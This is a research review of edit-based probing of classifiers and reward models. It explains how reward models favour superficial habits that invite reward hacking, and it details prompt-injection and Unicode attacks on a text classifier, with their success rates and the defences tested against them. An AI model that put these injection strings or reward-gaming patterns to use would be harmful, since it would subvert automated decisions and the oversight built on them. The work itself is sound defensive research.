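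In one run, the agent first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by educational settings. But among the new pictures, those of a child touching or holding the bear scored highest, so the agent changed its conclusion. It also found that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, which detects objects in pictures, gives pedestrians higher scores when there is a crosswalk.

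The same approach can compare models. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) used StyleGAN, a generator with internal channels that can be adjusted separately, to find changes that influence a classifier, and sorted them into relevant and spurious. For a ResNet, 86 of 415 influential inputs (21%) were spurious, compared with 113 of 168 (67%) for SWAG, a model trained with weaker supervision. A car detector responded to changes in contrast and colour saturation and to a bronze tint, all of which are irrelevant to whether an object is a car.

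Generated pictures let a prober test rules about settings and lighting, which can't be pasted into a picture as objects. But a generated picture differs from the old one in more than the supposed feature. Pictures of pedestrians on crosswalks probably also show more of the street, a different camera angle and people walking in profile. Li and colleagues vary the other details within each set, but that does not help if a detail changes along with the feature. If the rule is right, removing only the crosswalk from one of these pictures should lower the score.

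## Small realistic edits that change the answer, in images and in text

A counterfactual is a small, realistic edit to an input that changes the classifier's answer, such as removing only the crosswalk from a picture so that a detector misses the pedestrian. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that the requirements for a good edit conflict. It should be small enough to alter only what matters to the classifier, but large enough for a person to notice and understand. The edited input must also look like the inputs the classifier normally receives.

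An edited picture can show that a classifier is sensitive to an object's size, to the picture's overall colour or to the absence of something. The more common way to explain an image classifier is a heatmap of the pixels that contributed most to its answer. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) note in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that heatmaps can miss sensitivity to size or overall colour, and can't highlight something that is absent.

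### When the correct label should change

Unlike an adversarial example, a counterfactual can change the correct label. Delzer and Bender illustrate this with a classifier that distinguishes smiling from unsmiling faces in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They had added a watermark to every photograph and made it bolder on most of the smiling ones. Changing a person's mouth into a smile switched the classifier's answer to "smiling", and so did making the watermark bolder while leaving the mouth alone.

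The first edit is a true counterfactual because the person is now smiling, so the new answer is correct. The second is a false counterfactual because the correct label is still "not smiling". It is also an adversarial example, although it looks realistic and has a visible cause.

Someone who knows the correct label has to decide whether an edit is a false counterfactual. In microscope images of rat ovaries, growing follicles are usually larger than primordial ones, but biologists tell them apart by the layers of cells around the egg. An edit that enlarges a follicle without adding cells is therefore a false counterfactual, though a person who didn't know this rule might well accept it as true.

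Delzer and Bender use "adversarial example" more narrowly, for faint changes that can look like noise, and write that these provide no information about the concepts a model relies on. The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues showed that this claim is too strong, though a person who looks at the changes will usually learn very little.

### Searching among realistic pictures

To find a counterfactual, a program can follow the classifier's gradient, as PGD does, while a diffusion model keeps the picture realistic. To train such a model, developers mix each image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

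$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level $t$ rises, and the network learns to estimate the noise so that the program can subtract it. Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, describe how a method called ACE, which Jeanneret and colleagues published in 2023, uses such a model as a filter:

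1. Make a copy $x'$ of the photograph.
2. Add noise to the copy up to an intermediate level $\tau$, and let the diffusion model remove it. Call the cleaned picture $F_\tau(x')$.
3. Compute the classifier's loss for the target class on the cleaned picture.
4. Follow the gradient back through the classifier and the diffusion model, and change $x'$ to lower the loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the classifier gives the target class.
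6. Keep only the areas that changed most, restore the rest from the original, and use the diffusion model to smooth the joins.

The filter works because the noise it adds hides faint patterns. Suppose an attack changes pixels by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. If $\alpha_\tau$ is 0.64, step 2 shrinks the change to 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.024 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, which is 25 times as large. The diffusion model has learned what photographs look like, so it is unlikely to restore the pattern. A smile is a much larger change than the attack's pattern, so it is more likely to remain after filtering.

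But the gradient also passes through the filter, so the search can find patterns that survive the filter but mean nothing to a person. Collins and colleagues had a similar problem when they steered a diffusion model with a classifier. A later method, SCE (Smooth Counterfactual Explorer), is meant to avoid this problem by training a copy of the classifier with smoother gradients and following those instead.

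The search can also change a compact code for the picture instead of its pixels. Ha and Bender compared the two approaches on models that predict a number, such as a person's age. Changing pixels altered less of the picture, but changing the code gave better images and allowed larger changes to their content.

### One property at a time

A single edit can mislead when a classifier relies on several features. Suppose a classifier scores a face as 0.5 × hair lightness + 1 × femininity, and answers "blond" if the total is above 0. A face with a score of −1 needs an increase of 1. The shortest edit, by straight-line distance, raises hair lightness by 0.4 and femininity by 0.8. A person who sees both changes can't tell whether either alone would have been enough.

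Two separate edits are more informative than the mixed edit. Changing the answer requires raising hair lightness alone by 2 or femininity alone by 1. Each of these edits is larger than the mixed one, but together they show that the classifier responds to both properties and is twice as sensitive to femininity, the wrong property.

Researchers call an edit sparse if it alters few properties, and a set of edits diverse if they alter different ones. To measure sparsity, they can use a second model to estimate how much each of $d$ properties changed, and put the list of changes $\Delta$ into this formula:

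$$\frac{\sqrt{d} - \|\Delta\|_1 / \|\Delta\|_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

Here $\|\Delta\|_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the changes, and $\|\Delta\|_2$ is their straight-line length. An edit to one property scores 1, and an equal change to all of them scores 0. The mixed edit above scores 0.18. The usual measure of diversity is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the changes two edits make.

SCE enforces both properties during the search. One mechanism confines each edit to a single feature, and another locks the parts of the picture that earlier edits changed, so the next edit has to change a different part. This works well for features that occupy different places, such as a mouth and a watermark, but fails for features that overlap, such as the shape of a face and the lighting on it. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, report that it is hard to get more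 than two edits per picture from SCE.

### Counterexamples for Clever Hans classifiers

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. Researchers use his name for classifiers that are right for the wrong reason. An ordinary test set rarely exposes them, because the misleading signal is usually in the test data too. One such classifier was trained to judge the brightness of a small square, but the brightness of the background matched the answer in 98% of its training images. According to Delzer and Bender, it got 97.5% of similar images right, but only 51.1% on a balanced set in which the background was unrelated to the answer.

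Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses edits to find and repair such faults. For each training image, the program makes counterfactuals, which are edited versions that the classifier assigns to the opposite class. A teacher, who may be a human expert, then decides whether each edit changed the property that defines the class. The program discards the counterfactuals where it did (the true ones) and adds the others (the false ones) to the training data with their original label. For instance, if brightening the background changed the classifier's answer to "bright square", the program adds the edited image as a dark square. The classifier then trains on the enlarged set.

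Bender and colleagues tested this on five datasets in 2025. They averaged the accuracies for the four combinations of class and shortcut, so a classifier that relies entirely on the shortcut scores about 50%.

| Task | Shortcut | Before repair | Best other method | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | Watermark | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
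| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumour in tissue | Hospital's colour cast | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicle stage | Follicle size | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

After the repair, the edits switched from altering the background to altering the square, from the watermark to the facial expression, and from the size of the follicle to the cells inside it. This is further evidence that the classifiers had changed what they relied on.

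Bender and colleagues say that CFKD was at a disadvantage because they gave the competing methods perfect labels for the shortcut. But CFKD also had help, since its teacher in most experiments was another classifier trained on data without the artificial correlation. Someone who had such data could use that classifier directly.

They also tried a teacher that accepted and rejected edits at random, and the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. This shows that wrong feedback does harm, but it is a poor test of whether extra images help by themselves. Another variant tests that better, using a diffusion model to generate extra training images without targeting the classifier's weaknesses. These images raised accuracy to 63.1% on the smiling task and 54.9% on the squares task, and made no difference on the other three.

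The repair depended heavily on the method used to make the edits. With ACE instead of SCE, it worked just as well on the smiling task (79.4%) but had no effect on the squares or the tumours. A method that exposes one shortcut may therefore miss another, so a classifier may still rely on a shortcut even when a search finds none.

### Faster edits through a foundation model

SCE makes about one counterfactual every 50 seconds, because it has to send gradients through a diffusion model many times. In January 2026, Bender and Morik introduced DiDAE, which needs no gradients. It uses a foundation model, a large model that people reuse for many tasks, such as CLIP:

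1. Compute the picture's embedding $z$.
2. Choose a direction $v_k$ from a dictionary of directions, each meant to stand for one property.
3. Move the embedding along it: $z' = z + \delta_k v_k$.
4. Let a diffusion model draw a picture from $z'$. The program also gives it a record of the noise that reproduces the original, which helps to preserve the pose and layout.

The dictionary can come from labelled attributes or from a sparse autoencoder. Because each edit follows one direction, the teacher can judge that direction once instead of every picture.

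Bender, Kunz and colleagues improved the method in October in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026). The new version moves each property to the most extreme value it takes in a set of real images, so the edit is large enough to see but unlikely to produce nonsense. It made 47.8 edits per second on the squares, about 2,400 times as many as SCE.

They compared how useful the edits were by measuring gain, the share of the remaining error that the repair removes. For example, a rise from 51.1% to 94.5% is a gain of 89%. SCE still did better on the squares (90.6% against 77.0%), while DiDAE did better on blond hair (35.5% against 23.4%) and tumours (35.0% against 22.2%). The difference on tumours is uncertain because DiDAE's results varied by about 10 points between runs and SCE had only one run. In January, SCE led on both squares and hair.

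Because each edit is fast, a program can also search a whole dictionary of directions for the ones that a classifier uses. It first fits a linear model to imitate the classifier and uses that model to predict which edits will change the answer. If a picture's score is −2 and each step along a direction adds 0.5, the edit needs four steps to bring the score to 0. If more than three steps would take the picture outside the range of real images, the program skips the edit. Otherwise it generates the edited picture, runs the real classifier on it, and recomputes the picture's embedding to check that the intended property changed.

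An experiment by Bender, Kunz and colleagues shows why these checks matter. They trained a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats, and arranged the training data so that a jet of water indicated the correct class. The linear model predicted that the water-jet direction would change 444 answers, and 92 of those changes passed both checks. Another direction, which an automatic labelling tool had named "hertfordshire", had 309 predicted changes, but only 4 passed. Ranked by predictions alone, it would have come second. The test was easier than a real search, though, because the researchers used the same dictionary to plant the fault and to search for it.

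The method found a previously unreported association between railway tracks and freight cars in a classifier trained on ordinary photographs of freight and passenger cars. Training on the edits raised average accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. This gain is weak evidence that the association did much harm, because the classifier had misclassified only one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Correcting the freight car error alone would raise the average by about 0.9 points.

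The edits were hard to interpret. Many redrew the whole scene instead of adding rails, and some left only an empty track, which the classifier still classified as a freight car. The direction seems to represent a view down a receding track rather than rails in general.

### A shortcut that survived the repair

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other methods on nine versions of the same five tasks. CFKD had the highest average accuracy on six and the second highest on two. It ranked lower on the ninth, a version of the tumour task in which 98% of the tumour images came from one hospital, while the healthy images came equally from two. There, CFKD left average accuracy unchanged at 75.4% and lowered accuracy in the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%. Retraining only the last layer on a small balanced set raised the average to 81.8%.

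Some of the edits did pick up the shortcut, mainly changing the colour cast that distinguishes the hospitals, while others appeared to change the cells. Delzer and Bender could not work out what was wrong with the edits, because judging an edited tissue image takes expert knowledge and nobody knows what the ideal edit would look like. A shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation, because the version that CFKD repaired, from 55.3% to 78.7%, had just as few tumour images from the rarer hospital.

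It is presented as a reproducibility study but is not an independent check. Bender worked on both papers, and CFKD's results on the five versions they share are identical to the decimal. Other figures changed in ways that make CFKD's advantage on the follicles look smaller. Accuracy before repair is now 72.5% instead of 65.9%, and retraining the last layer reaches 82.7% instead of 73.3%, only 1.2 points below CFKD.

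### Finding biases in reward models

A reward model judges which of two answers to a prompt is better. It gives each answer a score, and the difference between the scores determines how strongly it prefers one:

$$P(\text{A is better than B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A lead of 1 corresponds to a probability of 73%, and a lead of 2 to 88%. Developers train reward models on human preferences and then use their scores to train language models. If a reward model gives higher scores to a superficial habit, such as a confident tone, the language model may learn the habit instead of giving better answers, which is known as reward hacking.

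He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, look for such habits by editing answers:

1. Take two answers to the same prompt, one with a higher score than the other.
2. Ask a language model, the explainer, to propose specific behaviours that might account for the difference, such as "summarises the main point at the end".
3. Rewrite the lower-scoring answer to add the behaviour, and the higher-scoring one to remove it, changing as little else as possible.
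4. Score both rewrites. Keep the proposal only if adding the behaviour raised the score and removing it lowered the score.
5. Train the explainer to prefer proposals that passed over those that failed.

The edits test whether the reward model's score moves in the predicted direction. They don't have to reverse the model's preference, so many are not counterfactuals in the strict sense.

The table shows the share of proposals that passed in both directions, for an explainer built on the small language model Qwen3-4B. In its first training stage, the explainer learned to imitate proposals written by GPT-4o. The "fixed list" column shows results for an older method that chooses from attributes people wrote in advance.

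| Reward model | Fixed list | GPT-4o | Explainer before step 5 | Explainer after step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21.1% | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork | 23.1% | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral | 19.2% | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

The feedback helped with all three reward models, but more than half of the proposals still failed. If scores rose and fell at random, a quarter of proposals would pass, so the older method did no better than chance by this standard. Some of the improvement may come from learning to propose behaviours that are easy to edit, because training and evaluation used the same kind of test.

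Some behaviours that affect a reward model's score do make an answer better, so when He and colleagues repair a model, they treat as biases only those that seem unrelated to quality. They take pairs of answers that people have ranked, add the behaviour to the worse answer, and check that it is still worse. They then train the reward model to keep scoring the other answer higher. This is the same idea as CFKD, in which an edited picture keeps its original label. The repaired models did better on tests of reward hacking and largely kept their general ability to judge answers.

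The reward model's score can also guide the search directly. As a language model writes an answer word by word, the search favours continuations that the reward model scores wrongly, for example by giving a bad answer a high score. Nobody has to guess the behaviour first, so this method can find failures that an explainer would never propose. But it produces individual answers, and someone still has to work out what they have in common and test that pattern with further edits.

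### The editor's habits and the classifier's

All these methods use one model to examine another, and the editing model has learned correlations of its own. If almost all the blond people in a diffusion model's training images are women, the model may make a face more feminine whenever it lightens the hair. Someone comparing the two pictures could then conclude that the classifier relies on sex, when only the diffusion model links sex with hair colour.

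The diffusion model that edits the images in CFKD could easily have learned the same shortcut as the classifier. Delzer and Bender trained both on the same biased images, and in most tasks only eight of the 800 training images belonged to each rare group.

One common check is to train a second classifier to imitate the first and see whether the edit also changes the second one's answer. This rules out quirks of a single network, but it doesn't show that the edit means anything to a person. On the blond-hair task, 96.5% of the SCE edits that changed the first classifier's answer also changed the second's. Yet when Bender, Kunz and colleagues looked at 16 randomly chosen faces, many of those edited by SCE had painted masks and odd textures. They point out that a universal attack would also pass all their measures of edit quality.

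For this reason they give most weight to gain, which they measure on real photographs. They argue that learning a meaningless pattern would not help the classifier with those photographs. Gain is still indirect evidence about any particular feature. In the 2025 experiments, CFKD improved accuracy even when the planted shortcut no longer correlated with the answer. Bender and colleagues suggest that it had corrected other, unidentified shortcuts.

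For text, testing both the addition and the removal of a behaviour gives some protection against side effects of rewriting. Suppose the behaviour adds $m$ to the score, and rewriting an answer for any reason adds $h$, perhaps because the rewriting model tidies up the prose. Adding the behaviour then changes the score by $m + h$, and removing it changes the score by $-m + h$. The score rises in the first case and falls in the second, as predicted, only if $m > |h|$, so a behaviour with no effect can't pass the test.

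The protection fails if adding and removing have different side effects. Adding almost anything makes an answer longer and removing it makes the answer shorter, so a reward model that simply prefers long answers would confirm many of the proposals, whatever they were about.

Reber and colleagues proposed a correction in 2024, mentioned by He and colleagues, that compares two rewrites instead of comparing a rewrite with the original. For example, an answer with a closing summary might score 5.0, and a rewrite without the summary 4.2. A second rewrite that puts the summary back might score 4.6. The summary accounts for only 0.4 of the original drop of 0.8, and the rest comes from the rewriting. This comparison cancels the effects of rewriting habits that affect both rewrites equally, but the version with the summary is still longer. To separate the effect of the summary from the effect of length,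 a prober can add an irrelevant sentence of the same length as a control, or use fixed edits that need no rewriting model.

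## A complete probe of one text classifier with 81 edits

Fixed edits avoid the side effects of a rewriting model because the prober knows exactly what each edit adds or removes. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) applied 81 fixed edits to a text classifier called Laya. They identified which part of a successful attack made it work, then measured how well defences built from some kinds of attack worked against other kinds.

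### Laya and the edits

Laya is an open-weight model with 421 million parameters. It takes a text, a question and a list of options, and gives each option a probability. For a support ticket, the options might be "billing", "technical" and "other", each with a short description. The caller can change the options with every request, but within one request Laya works like any classifier with a fixed set of classes. It writes no text, so an attacker can only shift its choice among the options. That can still do harm, because software may act on the choice before anyone reads the ticket.

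Khan and P mainly compared two versions of Laya on 566 test items with three, five or twelve options. The released model got 74.7% right, and their fine-tuned version, trained on 2,818 more examples, got 87.1%. Of those training examples, 109 included a sentence meant to steer the answer.

Each edit is a fixed rule that a program applies to every item, so all models receive identical inputs. Eighteen edits belong to build families, which anyone designing a defence may look at. Another 49 belong to held-out families, and the remaining 14 are controls that test the parts of an attack separately.

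The table shows the average success of each family, counting only items that the model got right before the edit. An attack succeeds if the model chooses the attacker's option, except in the four families marked "any error", where any wrong answer counts.

| Kind of edit | Role | Edits | Released | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to choose an option | build | 5 | 49.6% | 24.1% |
| An option's name, written like a label | build | 5 | 47.1% | 21.8% |
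| Typos, capitals, look-alike and invisible characters (any error) | build | 5 | 22.8% | 19.1% |
| Irrelevant boilerplate (any error) | build | 3 | 18.6% | 15.9% |
| Commands in new wording | held out | 5 | 59.3% | 36.3% |
| Imitations of chat markup or a model's reply | held out | 5 | 60.3% | 36.6% |
| Claims that someone has confirmed an option | held out | 5 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Sentences added to an option's description | held out | 6 | 2.1% | 1.6% |
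| An extra option or a fake question | held out | 4 | 24.2% | 10.6% |
| Other Unicode tricks (any error) | held out | 12 | 36.2% | 34.9% |
| Commands with disguised spelling | held out | 5 | 29.0% | 15.5% |
| Long passages that name an option | held out | 5 | 38.1% | 21.1% |
| New irrelevant boilerplate (any error) | held out | 2 | 16.9% | 22.0% |

The averages don't show how much edits within a family differed. An imitation of the model's own output was the strongest single edit, winning on 85.6% of items for the released model and 60.6% for the fine-tuned one. An imitation of a chat, from the same family, won on only 35.7% and 15.6%.

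Some of the successful attacks may not have caused the classifier to make an error. One edit adds an option that copies the correct option's description under another name, and choosing the copy is arguably right. A person might also treat a reviewer's confirmation as real evidence. Khan and P kept the original labels for all the edited items. In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked Jev, a commercial model of the same type, and had language models check whether each edit preserved the correct answer. For edits that added a nearly correct option, this check lowered the success rate from 38.4% to 8.3%.

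### Taking an injected sentence apart

A sentence ordering the model to choose "billing" contains a command and an option's name, and it also makes the text longer. Any of these could be responsible for the error. The controls add the parts separately:

| Added to the text | Released | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated word | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| A command that names no option | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| The option's name alone | 22.2% | 7.1% |
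| The option's description without its name | 25.1% | 16.6% |
| A statement that the option is wrong | 31.9% | 3.4% |
| A harmless remark containing the name | 40.4% | 13.8% |
| The most successful build-family command | 66.0% | 37.1% |

For the released model, a command without a name had little more effect than an unrelated word, while the name alone made the model choose the named option on 22% of items. The negated statement is the most informative control. A sentence saying that the answer is not "billing" made the model choose billing on 32% of items, although a person would take it as evidence against billing. The model therefore seems to treat an option's name as evidence for that option, largely regardless of what the sentence says about it.

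Commands still add something once there is a name for them to act on. The build-family commands won on an average of 50% of items, compared with 40% for the harmless remark, although Khan and P write that a casual mention does as well as a command.

By contrast, the fine-tuned model usually treats the negated statement correctly, and a name has much more effect inside a command or a claim than on its own. These differences may not come from the 109 examples with steering sentences, because the two models differ in all 2,818 training examples.

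Two more sets of controls varied how many times a sentence appeared and where. Using eight copies instead of one lowered the success rate from 51% to 44% for the released model and from 30% to 18% for the fine-tuned one. A single copy worked best at the end of the text and worst at the start. If Laya only counted matching words, extra copies should have raised the success rate, regardless of where the sentence appeared.

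### Removing the name

If the attack depends on the name, removing the name should stop it. Khan and P tried removing it from the list of options and from the text.

They first renamed the options A, B, C and so on, so that names in the text no longer matched any option's name. The average success rate of the three held-out families of commands, imitations and claims fell from 61% to 43% for the released model, and from 37% to 26% for the fine-tuned one. If the attack depended only on matching names, the rate should have fallen to a few per cent, as low as the rate for the command that names no option.

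The most likely explanation is that Laya also matches the name in the text to the option's description. A sentence about "billing" still resembles a description about invoices and payments, even when that option is renamed A. This fits the control that added a description without a name, which succeeded 25% of the time. A prober could test the explanation directly by swapping the names "billing" and "technical", leaving the descriptions in place, and injecting a sentence that names billing. The model is matching meanings if the option about invoices gains, or names if the option now called "billing" gains.

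Khan and P found clearer support for the original reading when they deleted every option name from each input to the fine-tuned model and measured how much the output changed. The change was usually much larger for successful attacks than for the same items without an attack. Across the held-out families that use words or extra options, a randomly chosen successful attack showed a larger change than a randomly chosen unattacked item about 95% of the time.

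The same measurement can detect attacks. Khan and P set its threshold on four of their six groups of items so that 5% of ordinary texts would trigger it. On the other two groups, it detected 67% of successful held-out attacks, with a false alarm rate of 8%.

Laya's input format, which presents each option as a name followed by a description, helps to explain why names have so much influence. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) reports that replacing all the descriptions with a placeholder lowered the released model's accuracy on three classification tasks only from 86.7% to 86.2%. Attaching each name to another class's description lowered it to 12.4%.

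They then changed the code so that names no longer entered the input, and accuracy was 83.1% whatever the options were called. They also added names to the input of VON, a similar model that had never received them, and its accuracy was then 85.7% with correct names and 22.8% with misleading ones. Because neither change altered any weights, this is strong evidence that the input format causes the dependence on names.

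In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) looked for where in the network names enter the decision. Laya puts a marker in front of each option and computes the option's score at that marker. They blocked the connections that carry information from an option's name to its marker in 4 of the 28 layers. The fine-tuned model then followed a misplaced name on 16% of questions, down from 67%, and its accuracy with correctly placed names stayed at 90%. The released model followed a misplaced name on 28% of questions, down from 54%.

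They also trained a version on examples with misplaced names, and it followed such names only 11% of the time. But when they blocked its connections to the descriptions, the figure rose to 56%. The network still used the names, but the descriptions had outweighed them. A test can therefore miss a feature that the model still contains.

Both studies moved names between options rather than injecting sentences into the text. They show that names strongly influence Laya's decisions, but an injected name may affect them through different connections.

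### Character edits

The released model's tendency to follow names can't explain why changes to single characters do so much damage, because these changes don't mention an option. Adding an invisible space after every character made 72% of the fine-tuned model's right answers wrong. Replacing letters with full-width versions did the same to 71%, and replacing every letter that has a Cyrillic look-alike did so to 57%.

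Before Laya processes a text, a program divides it into tokens, which are common words or parts of words. An ordinary word may be a single token, but the same word with invisible characters inside it breaks into many. Across 16 character edits, the share of right answers lost tended to rise with the increase in tokens. The rank correlation was 0.96 for the fine-tuned model and 0.95 for the released one, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the edits identically. Reversing the displayed direction of the text added few tokens and eliminated only 2.6% of right answers.

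Length alone is unlikely to be the cause. Adding 300 words of boilerplate after the text also adds hundreds of tokens, but the fine-tuned model lost only 16% of its right answers, about the same as with 100 words. Unlike the boilerplate, the character edits break up the words that Laya relies on.

Some of the damage may come from a limit on input length. According to *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026), the released configuration accepts at most 512 tokens and drops the end of any longer text. An edit that increases the number of tokens could push part of the message past that limit. Khan and P did not separate this effect from the effect of the broken words. Repeating the experiment with messages short enough to fit after every edit would separate the two.

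Deleting option names does not help detect these attacks. It was slightly worse than chance at distinguishing successful Unicode edits and floods of boilerplate from unattacked items, whereas low confidence worked fairly well.

### Defences against attacks they were not built for

Khan and P next asked whether a defence that stops the build families also stops the held-out ones. They wrote a filter that removes some invisible characters, converts Cyrillic look-alikes back to ordinary letters and deletes sentences that match a list of known attack phrases. They based it only on the build families and recorded a digital fingerprint of the code before they had any held-out results.

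For the fine-tuned model, the filter cut the success rate of build-family commands and label-like names by 72%, from 22.9% to 6.5%. It cut the success rate of the held-out sentences (new commands, imitations and claims) by 27%, from 36.8% to 27.0%. A phrase list removes particular wordings, and an attacker can name an option in many other ways.

A broader filter, written with the held-out families in mind, did much better. It lowered the success rate to 15.5% on the held-out sentences and from 34.9% to 1.5% on the Unicode tricks. Much of the original filter's weakness therefore came from deliberate omissions. Neither filter noticeably reduced the fine-tuned model's accuracy on ordinary items.

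Training on attacks helped far more against sentences than against Unicode tricks and new boilerplate. Khan and P added 761 rows containing build-family attacks, with the correct answers, to the fine-tuning examples. They also trained a comparison model with the same number of extra rows but no attacks. On held-out sentences, the attack success rate was 33% for the comparison model and 3% for the model trained on attacks. On Unicode tricks and new boilerplate together, the rates were 25% and 20%.

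They also trained models on one build family at a time. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of training took off the success rate:

| Attacks added in training | Held-out sentences | Unicode tricks |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | 30.0 | 2.2 |
| Names written like labels | 29.1 | 1.0 |
| Character noise | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Boilerplate | 15.8 | 1.8 |
| All four | 30.0 | 3.0 |

Training on names written like labels protected almost as well as training on commands. This supports the interpretation from the controls, since the common element in these attacks is an option's name in the text. But training on boilerplate, which contains no instruction, still gave about half as much protection, which complicates that interpretation. Perhaps the model learned to give less weight to any added sentence.

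Training on character noise cut the success rate of character-noise edits by only 5.8 points and barely helped against other Unicode tricks. Knowing which edits break up tokens was enough to predict which would do the most damage, but the training did not make the model robust to them.

### One string or the best of many

All these success rates are averages over fixed strings, the particular wordings that Khan and P wrote. An attacker who sees the model's probabilities can try several strings on the same text and keep the one that works. Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if string $j$ succeeds on item $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. With $n$ items and $K$ strings, the two rates are

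$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{best of } K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\, s_{ij}$$

Two defences with the same average attack success rate can have very different best-of-many rates. Suppose ten strings each succeed on 10% of items. Trying all ten succeeds on only 10% of items if they all work on the same ones, but on 100% if each works on a different tenth.

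Khan and P calculated both rates for the 34 held-out edits that aim at a particular option:

| Version of the fine-tuned model | One string | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 23.2% | 53.9% | 65.3% | 87.0% |
| Filter from the build families | 18.1% | 48.6% | 60.1% | 84.2% |
| Trained on the build families | 5.3% | 15.0% | 26.2% | 57.9% |
| Same training and the broader filter | 2.8% | 9.5% | 14.7% | 34.6% |

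The narrow filter cuts the average by about a fifth but leaves the best-of-34 rate almost unchanged. After training on attacks, more than half of the items still have at least one string that works, although the defense looks close to a solution if judged by the average. Renaming the options lowers the average slightly but raises the best-of-34 rate to 92.9%.

If each string had an independent 18.1% chance on every item, five attempts would succeed on about 63% of items and 34 attempts on nearly all of them. The actual figures were only 48.6% and 84.2%, so the strings tend to succeed on the same items. About one item in six resisted every string.

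The best-of-34 figure applies only if the attacker can test every string on each item. An attacker with only one attempt can't do that, but could still choose a string that works well in general. The 45 edits aimed at an option ranked in nearly the same order by success on the released and the fine-tuned models, with a rank correlation of 0.95. An attacker could therefore test strings on the public weights and send the best one to a company's private version.

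### What Khan and P had predicted

Khan and P wrote down 15 predictions before the experiments and added one, about renaming the options, after seeing some early results. File dates are the only record of this. Five predictions held, five held in part and six failed. These five held:

- The narrow filter would cut build-family sentence attacks by more than 70% and held-out ones by less than 50%.
- Choosing the best string would at least triple the average success against that filter. It raised success 4.6 times.
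- The fine-tuned model would be confident in its wrong answers. Its median confidence after successful commands in new wording was 0.97.
- The same attacks would tend to work on both the released and the fine-tuned model.
- The filters and the training would cost less than two points of accuracy on ordinary items.

Most of these successful predictions concern how attacks and defences behave in general. Khan and P were less successful at predicting which parts of the input would be vulnerable. They expected sentences added to an option's description to be more dangerous than sentences in the text, but those in the description were almost harmless. They also expected boilerplate after the text to lower accuracy by under two points, but 100 words of it turned about 17% of the right answers wrong. They wrongly expected that repeating a sentence would make it stronger, that its position wouldn't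 matter, and that training on one family of attacks would do little against others. Hiding the attack in invisible characters had an effect of about 3%, slightly more than they had allowed for.

The sixth failed prediction was that items on which a model was already unsure would be easier to attack. This was true of the released model but hardly at all of the fine-tuned one. Held-out sentences succeeded against 45% of the items in the fine-tuned model's least confident quarter and 39% of those in its most confident quarter. A company that sends only low-confidence answers to a person would miss many of these attacks. Laya's high confidence is unreliable even on ordinary inputs, where *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026) found that 26% of its answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong.

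Khan and P had predicted that the bare option name would achieve at least half the success of the best build-family command, but on the released model it achieved a third. They were right that the name matters, but they had underestimated how much the surrounding sentence adds.

### How far the results apply

A language model wrote all the test items and labels, and a second model agreed with 94% to 99% of the labels in the test files the items came from. Khan and P expect the ranking of the attacks and the differences between defences to carry over to real messages better than the exact success rates. Even within their data, five families of sentence attacks had an average success rate of 52.0% against the fine-tuned model on non-English text, but 12.7% on a set of 12 options that the model had not seen in training.

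Each family contains between two and twelve handwritten edits, so its average describes those edits better than it describes that kind of attack in general. Khan and P knew what was in the held-out families when they wrote the filter, though they tried not to use that knowledge. They trained each attack-resistant model only once. All the models share one underlying network design, and nobody used Laya's gradients to search for stronger strings.

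Studies of similar models suggest that the importance of names varies. *Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) tested Jev on 510 cases in which malicious content asked for a harmful action. The attacker's option won in only 1.8% of cases, and in 3.5% after a search guided by Jev's probabilities. Adding a demand to ignore previous instructions weakened the attack. The original texts were meant for agents that write and act, so they weren't designed to exploit the names of Jev's options. Success depended strongly on the safe option's initial lead. After the search, the attacker's option won in all 13 cases where that lead was at most 0.1, but in only 5 of the other 497.

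Khan and P conclude from such low figures that Laya is much easier to steer than Jev. Hu and colleagues later found results that weaken that contrast. With an adaptive search, direct commands changed 92.0% of Jev's correct decisions, and plausible but invalid arguments changed 77.2%. Much of the increase came from the search. In a sample drawn from all their methods, a single attempt changed 13.1% of decisions, while a full search changed 43.2%.

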